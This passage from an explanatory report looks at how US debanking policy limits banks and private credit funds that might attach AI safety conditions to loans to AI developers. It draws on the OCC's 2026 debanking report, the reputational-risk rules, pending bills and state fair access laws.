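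A bank's reason for considering local opposition matters. The OCC also criticized a bank whose policies called for extra review of customers that had faced community demonstrations, which the OCC saw as a concern about appearances. Yet banks openly study demonstrations when they finance data centers, because protests can delay a permit, and they can defend this practice by pointing to the cost of delay.

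#### Where the policy stands

The OCC published its final report on debanking on 14 October 2026, after reviewing about 420,000 pages from nine large banks. National Law Review's *OCC Final Report on Debanking Focuses on Subjective Risk Practices* says the report found policies that disadvantaged some customers but cited no violation of law. The OCC's head, Jonathan Gould, said banks do not have to serve everyone but should use objective, risk-based criteria. The OCC doubted that some banks' own scores for reputation, environmental and social risk measured much. A bank that gave each developer a safety score might face the same doubt unless it could link the score to losses.

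The nine banks include JPMorgan, Bank of America, Citibank and Wells Fargo, but not Goldman Sachs or Morgan Stanley. JPMorgan replied that its policies forbid political and religious discrimination and that the report discussed a limited number of past cases. Business Standard's *Nine large banks engaged in so-called debanking, says US regulator* also reports that consumer advocates see little evidence of a widespread problem.

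Banks have reason to be cautious even without a new law. The OCC can consider a bank's record on debanking when it reviews some license applications, and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau has promised to investigate the banks in the OCC's report. By November the OCC was considering a further rule against political and religious discrimination by banks, according to Legal 500's *OCC Releases Report On Large Bank “Debanking Activities”* (2026). A bank seeking approval for a merger might leave out an AI safety clause to avoid a dispute with regulators.

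The April rule binds the OCC and FDIC, not banks. It bars the agencies from encouraging banks to close accounts or take other actions solely because a lawful business is politically disfavored (OCC, 2026). The Federal Reserve proposed a similar rule in February (Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor, *OCC and FDIC Issue Reputational Risk Final Rule*, 2026). In June all three agencies removed more references to reputation risk from their guidance (Federal Reserve, *Agencies remove additional references to reputation risk*, 2026). A bank may still choose a safety condition for its own reasons, but American supervisors are unlikely to recommend one because of public opinion.

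Congress may go further. Spencer Fane's *The Debanking Minefield*, a law firm's guide from 2026, describes two bills. The FIRM Act would codify the removal of reputation risk from supervision, and committees in both chambers had approved it. The Fair Access to Banking Act would require banks to use impartial, individual risk analysis in their decisions, and was still in committee.

Some states already have fair access laws. Mondaq's *Federal And State Efforts Intensify Focus On 'Debanking'* names Florida, Tennessee and Idaho, and says such laws generally bar institutions from refusing service based solely on factors such as political opinions or environmental, social and governance (ESG) standards. A developer might argue that an AI safety standard is an ESG standard. According to the OCC, state laws led many banks to replace bans on certain industries with closer reviews in 2023 and 2024,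 so these laws can change bank policies well beyond a single state.

| Legal limit | Does it reach private credit? | Conditions it leaves room for |
|---|---|---|
| Liability for control | Yes | Reports, audits and covenants, if the lender doesn't run the developer |
| Competition law | Yes | A lender's own conditions, or terms that lenders negotiate for one loan |
| Federal fair access policy | Mostly no, because bank regulators carry it out | Conditions based on an objective assessment of the individual borrower's risk |
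| State fair access laws | Depends on which institutions each law covers | Usually conditions based on measurable financial risk |

A bank can most easily defend a loan condition legally by arguing that it protects the bank's money, but a safety condition, by definition, goes beyond what repayment requires. Banks can partly avoid this conflict by choosing terms that serve both safety and repayment, such as liability insurance or prompt reports of incidents that could lead to lawsuits. They would have more trouble defending a demand to delay a profitable model because it might harm strangers who could never sue. Private credit funds have more legal freedom to make that demand, but they would still need investors willing to accept the cost.
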